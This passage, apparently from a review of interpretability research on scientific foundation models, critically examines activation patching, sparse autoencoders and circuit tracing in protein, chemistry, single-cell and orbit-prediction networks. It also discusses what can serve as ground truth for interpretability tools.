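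The built-in physics also makes some parts of these networks readable without an SAE. In *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-Promoting Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cho, Yi and colleagues adapted MACE to new materials while keeping most of its weights unchanged. Changing at most about 3% of the weights worked as well as retraining them all. Because those weights belong to known mathematical functions, the team could see what had changed. For transition metals, the contribution of d orbitals, which largely determine how these metals bond, had grown. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) proposes building potentials whose internal quantities have a physical meaning from the start.

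Small size is a weaker explanation. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) notes that potentials are typically many orders of magnitude smaller than even moderate language models, but researchers have applied interpretability tools to other small models. The ESM-2 in InterPLM has only 8 million parameters, and Varadi's generator has 25 million. Depth may matter more, since all MACE models have just two layers (*Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, 2025), which leaves few intermediate stages to trace.

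Materials scientists also had other ways to interpret their models. Oviedo (2021), in *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry*, reviewed such methods three years before InterPLM. Researchers have long described an atom's surroundings with hand-designed formulas, and *Scalable Data-Driven Basis Selection for Linear Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) shows how to select a few of these terms to build an accurate and simpler potential. This serves some of the purpose of an SAE, using terms whose definitions are known in advance. These alternatives can't be the whole explanation, though, because chemists also had their own descriptors and still took up SAEs.

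The chemists' networks took strings as input, so SAEs could be used on them unchanged. SAEs can also be adapted to networks that work on atoms in space. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) describes an ordinary L1 SAE on a fluid simulator that, like many interatomic potentials, passes information between neighbouring points. The SAE expanded the 128 numbers at each point into 1,024 features.

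Researchers may also gain less from interpreting an interatomic potential than from interpreting a protein model. A protein model learns from sequences that evolution produced, and nobody has a complete theory of what those sequences contain. An interatomic potential learns to imitate DFT, and a physicist who wants to know what DFT predicts for a material can usually run the calculation.

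## Causal tests inside scientific models

Researchers can combine ablation and patching to trace how a scientific model arrives at a prediction. They usually call the result a mechanism, which can mean either how the model computes its answer or how nature produces the phenomenon being predicted.

A model can correctly predict a feature of proteins through a mechanism that has almost nothing in common with the one that produces it in cells. A cell begins building a protein at a signal in its RNA that also codes for methionine, so new proteins begin with that amino acid. The smallest ESM-2 model predicts this first methionine using an attention head that collects a methionine signal from the marker before each sequence.

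Patching and ablation change numbers inside the network, so they give direct evidence only about how the network computes. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, a post by a team that traces circuits in ESM-2, describes this work as tracing "the Circuits of Life" and proposes using such models to learn about the microscopic world. But unlike a microscope image, which is formed by light from the specimen, ESM-2's circuits come from training on a database.

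Causal tests are also rarer than SAEs and probes. Protein researchers have used probes since 2019 and SAEs since 2024, but the main studies that patch activations between two runs of a protein model date from 2026. One likely reason is that patching takes more preparation. A team can train an SAE on any large collection of sequences, but patching requires a specific prediction to explain and two inputs that differ in little besides what changes that prediction. Such pairs are harder to find in biology than in ordinary language.

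### The methionine circuit on its own

Jedryszek and Crook compared a clean run, where the blank was at the first position, with a corrupted run, where it was inside the protein. They traced the difference between the runs to the activation at the blank, then narrowed down the source further.

An attention head computes a query for the position it is updating and a key for every position it can draw on. It gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query best. The head that writes the methionine signal is L6H8 (head 8 in layer 6). For this head, the key at the start marker is practically the same in both runs, so the difference has to lie in the query. Methionine's lead over its strongest competitor, measured in logits, averaged 3.73 in the clean run and −2.10 in the corrupted one. Copying only L6H8's query from the clean run into the corrupted run raised it to 1.99:

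$$\rho = \frac{1.99 - (-2.10)}{3.73 - (-2.10)} = \frac{4.09}{5.83} \approx 0.70$$

That single query made methionine the top prediction in 93% of cases. A query combines content built up by earlier layers with a rotation that encodes position. Copying only the clean content worked in 34% of cases, and copying only the clean rotation worked in 1%.

Patching can locate parts that matter without showing that they are enough by themselves. To test whether a proposed circuit was enough, Jedryszek and Crook set everything outside it to zero. In a milder version of the test, they did this only at the blank, so the network still processed the rest of the sequence normally.

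| What they kept at the blank | Methionine ranked first |
|---|---|
| L1H8 (head 8 in layer 1) | 50% |
| L6H8 | 5% |
| Both heads, with their separate outputs added together | 15% |
| Both heads, with L1H8's output feeding into L6H8's query | 100% |

L1H8 helps build the query that L6H8 uses, so adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer. The stricter version of the test zeroed components at every position. Attention in layers 1 and 6 then produced no methionine predictions. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4 at the start marker, while keeping the attention at the blank, brought the prediction back in 80.4% of sequences. The milder test had not shown that these MLPs were essential because it left them running at the start marker, where L6H8 gets its signal.

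The isolated circuit also predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside proteins, compared with 0% for the full network. So the circuit stays active at those positions in the full network, but stronger signals from other circuits override it. The same can happen at the first position. When a run of alanines followed the blank, methionine's logit stayed roughly constant as the run grew, while alanine's rose and overtook it after nine or ten alanines. In the mixed set of 63 sequences, the six failures were all sequences of one repeated amino acid, and methionine ranked second in each.

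A confident methionine prediction therefore tells a biologist mainly that nothing else in the sequence produced a stronger signal.

### Repeats and folds

Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with mutations in one copy. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two larger protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use one copy to fill in a blank in the other. To make the corrupted input, they replaced each amino acid in the intact copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. The sequence still looked like a protein, but that copy no longer contained the right answer.

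They ranked components with a fast approximation of patching, kept the highest-ranking ones and gave all the others their values from the corrupted run. In ESM-3, about 14% of the attention heads and MLPs were enough to retain 85% of the model's performance on identical copies. Mutated copies required about 17%. The circuit for mutated copies also worked on identical ones, but the circuit for identical copies only partly worked on mutated ones.

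Some parts of the circuit were familiar from language models. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy from it, performed much of the computation. Other parts were specific to proteins, such as neurons that respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. In nature, the two copies start out identical and then drift apart through mutation. The circuit encodes some information about which mutations are common, but it works by finding the matching position and copying the amino acid, not by retracing that history. These findings cover only the cases that the models got right, about 79% of those with mutated copies.

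Predicting a structure is a harder problem. ESMFold does this by passing ESM-2's output through a folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks that keeps one list of numbers for each amino acid and another for each pair. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations for 15 to 20 amino acids in one protein's helix with those from a donor protein's hairpin, which is two strands folded back against each other. They left the input sequence unchanged. They also ran the experiment in the other direction. Replacing both kinds of list in all 48 blocks gave the predicted structure the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

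The team then patched one block at a time in the roughly 4,000 cases that had worked. Patching the lists for single amino acids had an effect only in early blocks, while patching the lists for pairs became effective later. Cutting the route from the single lists to the pair lists in roughly the first ten blocks stopped the patch from changing the pair lists at all. The trunk seems to move chemical information into the pair lists early and then compute distances there. By the late blocks, a linear probe on the pair lists explained about 90% of the variation in distance.

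Lu and colleagues found much the same order in two other structure predictors, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They also aligned OpenFold's pair lists with ESMFold's and transplanted them, which produced hairpins in at most about 15% of cases, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own lists. These results make it unlikely that the two stages are an accident of one design. They are weaker evidence about nature, because all three networks learned from the same public collection of protein structures. The stages are also steps in a calculation, and the experiment did not measure how real hairpins form over time.

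### Replacing the network with features

A circuit of features needs links between layers, which SAEs don't provide. Cross-layer transcoders, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) credits to Anthropic, are a way to get them. Where an ordinary transcoder uses the features of a single layer, a cross-layer transcoder uses features from all the layers up to $\ell$ to predict the MLP output there:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} + b^{\ell}$$

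Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions those features contribute to layer $\ell$. Researchers can replace the real MLPs with these approximations and run the result as a replacement model.

In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) built such a replacement, ProtoMech, for the smallest ESM-2. They trained probes to recognise protein families from the network's final MLP output, then gave the probes ProtoMech's version of that output. The average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and to 0.50 with ordinary transcoders. Circuits of about 150 features, under 1% of the total, reached 0.73. Their small size is more informative than their scores, because the search for a circuit kept adding features until it recovered at least 70% of the original performance, or as much as the full replacement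 could.

The replacement is only partial. ProtoMech still takes the attention outputs from the real ESM-2, so it doesn't show how information moves between positions, which was the central step in the methionine circuit. It uses the real outputs because errors accumulate and performance drops sharply when it has to reproduce those too. Language models have the same problem. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a language model whose activations all come from a cross-layer transcoder makes the same top prediction as the original on only about half of prompts. A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step in the original model's computation. If layer 1 affects layer 3 through layer 2, the transcoder may link layer 1 directly to layer 3, because that can take fewer features and still give an accurate output.

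*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, by Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026), has since applied the method to ProGen3, a protein generator. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) had already used ordinary transcoders on single-cell data.

### One drug, two spellings

General language models can answer a question about a drug correctly and then fail when the same question identifies the drug in a different way. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) tested seven models on 896 drugs, identified by common name, systematic name and SMILES string. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry model, gave the right medical use for 38.8% of drugs from the common name and 2.1% from the SMILES string. It was better at determining whether a molecule contains a benzene ring from the SMILES string (94.6%) than from the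 common name (76.7%).

ChemDFM could write the correct names of 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. It gave the right use for 40.3% of these drugs when given the name, but for only 3.2% when given the SMILES string, so failure to recognise the molecule doesn't explain the gap.

Saadi and Wang then patched activations between two prompts about what a drug treats, one with the drug's name and one with its SMILES string. They copied the activation at the last position of the name prompt into the SMILES prompt, one layer at a time, and measured the average log-probability of the correct answer. If this average is −2.0 with the name, −4.0 with SMILES and −1.9 after the patch, the patch has recovered 2.1 / 2.0, or 105%, of the gap. ChemDFM's recovery at its best layer was about 105%. Across the seven models, recovery at the best layer ranged from 76% to 138%.

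The control inserted an activation from a different drug with a different use. Recovery was negative in every model, from −31% to −208%, so inserting the activation from such a drug's name doesn't help. These figures cover only drugs for which the name had a clear advantage to begin with (491 of 896 in the largest model).

The control leaves open whether the copied activation carries the drug's identity or the answer itself, such as "pain". It could already contain the answer, because the best layers were at least halfway through each network and the patch was at the position just before the answer. Using a donor drug that treats the same condition would help to separate these possibilities. If ibuprofen's activation restored the answer for aspirin as well as aspirin's own did, the patch would be carrying the answer. The experiment would then show that the SMILES prompt never led to the answer,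 but not where the process failed.

Saadi and Wang also tested proteins instead of drugs, using UniProt accession codes (the protein database's serial numbers) in place of SMILES. They report that what a model can recall again depends on the identifier.

### What can go wrong with a patch

The most common worry is that an intervention puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. In the methionine study, for example, removing the positional rotation at the blank in any one layer left the prediction intact, but replacing it with the rotation for a position inside the protein weakened L6H8's attention to the start marker. Someone who ran only one of these tests might conclude that the rotation doesn't matter or that it is essential, depending on the test.

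Lu and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they threw out predicted structures with broken chains, colliding atoms or other signs of trouble. Fewer patches then counted as successes, but single-amino-acid patches still worked earlier than pair patches. In Boltz-1, though, pair patches now worked from block 3 to block 47, nearly the whole trunk, so "late" describes them poorly in that network. Second, they compared patches meant to bring distant parts of a protein together with random changes of the same size. The patches created contacts in 46% to 73% of cases, and the random changes in 6% to 9%. This rules out the possibility that any large disturbance would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that the network passes through the patched state when nobody interferes.

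Redundancy causes the opposite error by hiding parts that matter, as backup heads do in language models. Jedryszek and Crook found 12 heads in earlier layers that help to mark the first position. Giving all 12 the first position's rotation restored methionine at 79.3% of positions inside proteins, but doing the same to the best single head restored it at only 6.3%. Testing heads one at a time would have made most of them look negligible. Pomerants and colleagues repeated their search on different samples. The results varied, so they analysed only the heads that came up consistently, which were 149 of 1,152 in ESM-3.

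Causal tests are harder to interpret when variables are correlated. Lu and colleagues found a direction for electric charge by subtracting the average activation of negatively charged amino acids from that of positively charged ones. When they pushed the two arms of a helical region towards opposite charges, the network predicted hairpins. When they pushed the two strands of a hairpin towards the same charge, the strands moved about 10 angstroms apart. Both results fit the physics, since opposite charges attract and like charges repel. But the two groups of amino acids also differ in size and shape, so the direction could carry some of that information too. Random directions of the same size had weaker effects, but this doesn't rule out a role for size or shape, because random directions aren't correlated with either. Better evidence for charge is that the effect reversed with its sign, and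 that a separate direction for hydrophobicity changed the structure in a different way.

### From the network's circuits to the cell's

Correlation is a particular problem in single-cell data because the expression of genes involved in the same process tends to rise and fall together. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced circuits in Geneformer and scGPT, then compared them with the effects of silencing genes in real cells.

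Kendiukhov, who had already catalogued SAE features in both networks, ablated one feature at a time and measured the features in later layers, correcting for the SAE's reconstruction errors as Simon and Zou had done. The effect on a later feature is

$$d = \frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}$$

over 200 cells. If $d$ was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and more than 70% of the cells changed in the same direction, the pair counted as an edge. Four combinations of network, SAE and cells produced 96,892 edges. Noise would rarely produce an effect that consistent in 200 cells, so most of the edges are probably real effects inside the networks.

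Between 65% and 89% of the edges were "inhibitory", depending on the combination, meaning that removing the first feature lowered the second. The first feature had therefore been supporting the second. This is the reverse of the word's meaning in biology, where an inhibitor turns something down. Part of the drop may occur because each layer adds to the activations it receives. A direction removed early is then also missing later, and any later feature that points in a similar direction will weaken even if no layer has computed anything from it.

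The other headline figures depend on what chance would give.

| Result | Found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated edges whose two features share a biological term | About 53% in the main run of each network | Not tested |
| Pairs of biological processes linked in both networks | 1,142 | 107 |
| Silenced genes whose predicted targets responded unusually often | 36 of 599 | About 30 |
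| Gene pairs with the direction of change predicted correctly | 56.4% | 50%, if increases and decreases are balanced |

The 53% figure may not be far above chance, although Kendiukhov considers it so because the databases contain thousands of terms. Each feature can have many terms, and the ablated features were the 30 best-annotated ones in each layer tested. If every feature had 30 terms drawn at random from 1,000, about 60% of random pairs would share at least one. Some linked features share more than 100 terms. The figure also rose to about 69% with Geneformer SAEs trained on more tissues, and hardly changed when different cells went through the network. It therefore reflects the SAE's dictionary at least as much as the network's computation. The overlap between the two networks is stronger evidence because Kendiukhov measured the overlap expected by chance by shuffling the labels.

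The last row of the table matters most because it compares the circuits with cause and effect in living cells. The data came from an experiment that silenced 2,023 genes, one at a time, in a line of human leukaemia cells. Of these, 599 also appeared in the circuits. If ablating feature A lowered the activation of feature B, the prediction was that silencing a gene typical of A would lower the expression of genes typical of B. Over 282,250 gene pairs, the predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was just 0.038.

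Even 56.4% may overstate how well the circuits predict the direction of change. Chance agreement is about 50% only if increases and decreases are about equally common in either the predictions or the measurements. If 80% of the predictions were decreases, as in Geneformer's main set of edges, and 60% of the measured changes were also decreases, two unrelated lists would agree 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time.

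Kendiukhov concludes that the networks have learned which genes are active together, but not which gene controls which. The ablations don't contradict this, because a feature stands for a group of genes that are active together, and removing it can have a large effect on the network's later layers. The laboratory experiment silenced one gene and let the cell adjust the others, and neither Geneformer nor scGPT was trained to predict the result.

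## What counts as ground truth for an interpretability tool

When Kendiukhov checked single-cell circuits against gene-silencing experiments, the circuits gave the right direction of change for 56.4% of gene pairs. That is a poor score, but a comparable check would be hard to devise for most circuits in a language model. Kendiukhov argues that biological models are therefore the best real testbed for interpretability tools. If that is right, biologists can offer language-model researchers a much-needed way to find out which of their tools work.

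### The argument for biology as a testbed

The argument has three steps.

1. When researchers find a circuit in a language model, there is no outside fact that the circuit ought to match.
2. Biology has such facts, in curated databases and in screens where researchers silence thousands of genes and measure the effects.
3. Biological models are therefore the best real networks on which to test the tools.

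Some of a language model's output can be checked against outside facts, such as the Colosseum being in Rome or the rules of arithmetic and grammar. But these facts mostly concern the answer, not the steps that lead to it. Biologists can measure how one protein switches on a gene whose product then switches on another gene, while nobody can observe what went on in a writer's head to produce a sentence. Language-model researchers also lack an agreed substitute for outside facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a field whose methods use incompatible metrics, often without a comparison to baselines such as random activations.

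The second step is reliable. Biologists built the databases long before anyone trained an SAE on a cell model, so the labels are independent of the tools. Researchers can also run new experiments to check predictions that no database covers.

The third step depends on the unstated assumption that the network has learned the biology. Even a perfect tool would find no biology in a network that had learned none. The argument is stronger when it compares tools. If two tools run on the same network and one recovers far more known biology, gaps in what the network learned can't explain the difference. In InterPLM, for example, SAE features matched far more concepts than neurons did.

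Even a comparison between tools can mislead if one of them was trained using biological knowledge. ProtSAE guides its features towards biological concepts during training, so it could match more labels than an ordinary SAE while describing the network less accurately. A comparison is fair only if the tools had the same access to labels.

### What each kind of fact can test

Scientists have at least five kinds of ground truth, and they support claims of different strength.

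| Ground truth | Strongest claim it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Curated annotations | A feature coincides with something biologists have already named | Missing labels, and more labels for well-studied genes |
| Exact chemical rules | A feature coincides with a certain group of atoms | Structure only, not what the molecule does |
| Physical calculation | A prediction about a new molecule or material has the right value | Approximations in the calculation |
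| Perturbation experiments | Changing one thing in a cell changes another | Noise, cost and indirect effects |
| Held-out patients | A pattern also holds in people whose data played no part in finding it | The pattern may not be a cause |

Annotations are the weakest of the five because they only show agreement with what people already believe. A substructure test on a molecule is exact, but its answer is already in the input, so it can't show that the network has learned anything about how molecules behave.

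Physical calculations go further, because a researcher can swap one atom in a crystal that nobody has made, recompute its energy, and see whether a feature responds as expected. But they are a poor test of whether an interatomic potential matches nature if the potential was trained on the same kind of calculation, because agreement then shows only that it reproduces its training data well.

Of the kinds of ground truth in the table, only perturbation experiments directly test cause and effect in living cells. Suppose genes A and B rise and fall together because gene C controls both. A database may list A and B in the same pathway, and a feature that groups them will get a label. But silencing A leaves B unchanged, which shows that A doesn't control B. If B does change, the result is harder to interpret, because A may have acted on it through several other genes.

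A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease can be useful to doctors even if it is a by-product of the disease. Success in a second group of patients is therefore evidence that the marker is useful, but it does not explain how the marker is related to the disease.

### The single-cell atlas

The largest attempt to hold an interpretability tool to these standards covers two single-cell models. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer and all 12 layers of scGPT. Each SAE had four times as many features as its layer had dimensions, and kept the 32 strongest for each gene in a cell. This produced an atlas of 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features.

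To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than chance would predict. The groups came from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, 20 genes picked at random would include 0.2 of its members on average, and would include five or more about one time in a million. This kind of test gave labels to 45% to 59% of the features in each Geneformer layer and 29% to 34% in each scGPT layer.

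The test is lenient, so a label in the atlas means that a feature is related to a pathway, not that the feature reliably detects the pathway. In the example, 5 of the feature's 20 top genes belong to the pathway, and 195 of the pathway's genes are missing from the list. That gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.025 and an F1 of about 0.05, whereas Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5.

Kendiukhov reports that singular value decomposition misses 99.8% of Geneformer's features, and takes this as evidence of massive superposition. This figure is also less informative than it looks, because the comparison used only the 50 strongest patterns that the method found in each layer, against about 4,600 features. The study counted a match when cosine similarity was above 0.7, and at that cut-off one pattern can match at most two features unless those features overlap. Without such overlap, about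 98% of the features would have failed to match whatever the network had learned.

Kendiukhov also zeroed 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. Predictions for genes in the feature's labelled group typically changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. Some of that difference comes from the labelling method, because labels are based on the genes where a feature is most active, and zeroing the feature removes the most activity there. In scGPT the typical ratio was 0.98, but that test was weak because it replaced every gene's measured activity with 1.0.

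The hardest test used cells in which researchers had silenced a single gene. Kendiukhov chose 100 such genes, including 48 that code for transcription factors, the proteins that turn other genes up or down, and ran 20 cells for each through Geneformer. For 92 of the 100 genes, at least one feature in layer 11 changed. This is unsurprising, because the silencing had already changed the gene activity that Geneformer received as input.

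A stricter test checked whether the changed features were linked to each transcription factor's known target genes, as listed in TRRUST, a database of gene regulation. Only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%) passed, below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three passes would be expected by chance.

### Features without labels

Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing study ablated only the 30 best-labelled features in each layer it tested. Researchers who look only at features that match a pathway database will find that the network's circuits are full of known pathways, because they have excluded anything the database lacks before the analysis begins.

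*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed this filter for one layer. The study ablated all 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer that were active often enough to test, and measured the effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17. It found 1,393,850 edges, which are pairs of features in which removing the first consistently changed the second. Kendiukhov calls this a 27-fold increase over the earlier study's 52,116 edges, but the earlier total came from 120 features in four layers, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of dropping the filter.

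The new study used 20 cells per feature, compared with 200 in the earlier one, which makes the threshold much easier to reach by chance. If a later feature's changes varied randomly around zero, about 4% of pairs would pass the threshold with 20 cells, and almost none with 200. The 1.4 million edges are about 2.5% of the roughly 56 million pairs tested. They aren't necessarily noise, because many pairs probably show no change at all, and an edge also required the change to have the same sign in over 70% of cells. But it is hard to know how many edges are real without a comparison to random directions.

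Features had an average of 343 edges, but 72 had more than 1,000 and the top one had 2,138. Of the 20 best-connected features, 8 (40%) had no biological label. Kendiukhov correctly presents this as evidence that selecting features by label misses some of the most important ones. But it isn't evidence that important features are especially likely to lack labels. Across all 4,065 features, 46.2% were unlabelled, so 20 features picked at random would include about nine unlabelled ones.

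An unlabelled feature may represent biology that nobody has described, or it may be an artefact of the SAE or of how a laboratory prepared and measured the cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both biological and technical signals among the features of three such models. In the atlas, at least 95% of unlabelled features tended to be active together with labelled ones. This may be weak evidence that they are biological because, as Kendiukhov points out, the atlas sorts nearly all features into 6 to 12 groups per layer, so almost any feature would share a group with labelled ones.

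Labels can also distort the choice between tools. Suppose one SAE has 100 features, of which 60 match a database and 40 are noise. Another has 50 that match and 50 that track real processes missing from the database. The second describes the cell better, but the first has a larger share of labeled features. A researcher who tunes an SAE to increase that share will push it toward reproducing what the database already contains. The databases also cover some genes much better than others, because biologists have studied those genes far more.

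### When a feature fails to match

The main objection to the testbed argument is that known biology can't be used to tell whether the tool failed or the network never learned the fact. If biologists have established that one gene controls another, and an SAE has no feature that reflects the link, the network may never have learned it or the SAE may have missed it. The biological fact is the same in both cases.

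Kendiukhov attributes the 6.2% result to the network, Geneformer, because training the SAEs on more varied data barely helped. A second set of SAEs, trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well as the original leukaemia cells, raised the number of transcription factors with a specific response in layer 11 from 3 to 5. Five factors gained a specific response, three lost one and 40 stayed the same, which looks like random variation.

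But both SAEs had the same design, number of features and sparsity, so this comparison rules out only one way the tool could be at fault. The choice of SAE can matter a good deal. In the circuit-tracing study, using SAEs trained on more tissues raised the share of edges between biologically related features from about 53% to 69% with no change to Geneformer itself. However, that run also covered fewer features and layers, which may account for part of the rise.

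A third possible explanation is that the database, TRRUST, contains only a fraction of the real links between transcription factors and their targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. A correct feature could therefore fail the test.

Even the formula for measuring an effect can create a mismatch. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov ablated related features together and compared the combined effect with the separate ones:

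$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov inferred that the features are redundant and that Geneformer lacks a kind of logic common in cells, where a response may require several signals at once. However, the earlier tracing study defines $d$ as the average change divided by its standard deviation, and $d$ values don't add even when the changes themselves do. Suppose removing any one of three features changes a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so that each $d$ is 1. If the changes are independent and add, removing all three produces an average change of 3 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$. Then $d_{ABC}$ is 1.73 and the ratio is 1.73/3, or 0.58. The same calculation for two features gives 0.71. Both results are close to Kendiukhov's figures, so if the later study calculated $d$ in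 the same way, its ratios are not evidence of redundancy.

To tell whether the tool or the network is at fault, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the tool. One source is the network's own predictions. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of what these models know, simple linear models and even the average of the training data match or beat foundation models at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. Those tests didn't use an SAE, so they support Kendiukhov's view that the networks are weak on gene regulation. Agreement between different tools also supports it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), also by Kendiukhov, reached a similar conclusion from attention weights.

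Biological facts test an interpretability tool best when the network's behaviour already shows that it has learned them. The smallest ESM-2 nearly always predicts methionine at the start of a protein, so a tool that found no trace of that rule would be at fault. Poor predictions don't prove that a network lacks the knowledge, because it can contain information that never reaches its output. When drugs were written in SMILES, for example, ChemDFM contained information about their uses that it did not express in its answers.

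The same ambiguity limits what biologists can conclude from a circuit. Hu and colleagues recommend treating mechanisms found in a model as hypotheses to test, not as replacements for experiments in the relevant field.

### Good predictions without the law

Planetary motion removes one source of doubt because the law behind the data is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems outside its training data.

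The team then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. Their method, an "inductive bias probe", gives the network a small amount of data on a new task and examines its predictions for the rest, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations. A network that represents masses, positions and velocities should learn quickly to predict any simple quantity that depends on them, such as the force on a planet.

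They trained the network further on the sizes of the forces in 10,000 solar systems, then used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the software returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance at all. Four other samples produced four other formulas, all equally strange.

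The team also ran the procedure on a model that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the procedure recovered Newton's law. This control shows that the method can find the law when the necessary information is there, so the failure most likely lies in the network. Posner and colleagues treat both the orbit and single-cell cases as evidence that models often fail to learn real mechanisms, rather than merely being hard to interpret. The evidence is much stronger for the orbits, because the single-cell studies lack such a control.

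*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) later traced the failure to the way the network had received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly chosen list of numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. It never did so accurately. Probing its representations of the bins for the true coordinates gave an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Because gravity depends on distance, the network couldn't compute gravity well either.

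They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | Probe for forces ($R^2$) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With only two, it seems to compute the force. Two positions are enough for that method, because the next position $\vec r_{t+1}$ is approximately

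$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity, and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions.

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, and the ellipses were correct astronomy, since planets do move in them. A researcher who looked only for forces would have concluded that the network had learned the physics badly. The same data can have more than one correct description, so even complete knowledge of the world doesn't determine what a network ought to contain. Biologists face a harder version of this problem because they don't have a complete list of the correct descriptions of a cell.

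### Readable but not used

Another problem in the table is that a probe can read forces fairly well from the long-context network, even though the network seems to predict orbits without using them.

The same could happen in biology. A probe might be able to predict from a DNA model's activations how closely two species are related, even if the model has learned nothing about evolution. Suppose the input is a stretch of 1,000 letters, and species A differs from B at 10 positions and from C at 100. Anyone could work out from the letters alone that A is probably closer to B. A network that only copies its input forward would still have this information in its activations, and the probe would find it.

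In a related criticism, Vafa and colleagues argue that when a standard probe can recover several different descriptions of the same situation from a network's activations, its success doesn't show which one the network relies on.

Kendiukhov's exhaustive study strengthened 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. In the last layer tested, strengthening any of three features moved the predictions for every immature cell towards a mature pattern. In layer 11, strengthening any of four features moved the predictions away from maturity in most cells. The shifts were tiny, but a researcher who had labelled all 14 features "maturity" based on their activity would have been wrong about what most of them do in the network. Finding this out required an intervention. Facts about real immune cells could not have shown it, because the result concerns Geneformer's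 predictions.

### Ground truth about the network

To check whether a tool describes a network correctly, researchers need facts about the network. They have tried to get these facts from games, from circuits and behaviours they plant in networks, and from networks built to be readable.

Board games provide only partial ground truth. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and the list of moves determines the state of every square. Researchers can train a network on these lists and check whether a tool finds the board, without missing labels or experimental noise. But the network may not use the full board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on Othello, and about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. When the team further trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still got the set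 of legal moves right. It had apparently kept just enough of the board to know which moves were allowed. A tool that failed to find the full board in such a network might therefore be correct.

Planted circuits avoid this problem. Researchers write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compile it into the weights of a network, so they know every step of the computation. They can then test whether a tool finds a circuit that is definitely there. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* describes a method that perfectly recovered the circuits in two networks made with Tracr, one such compiler. However, a compiled program is far tidier than anything a network learns in training, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) introduces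 a method that does the reverse, extracting RASP programs from trained transformers.

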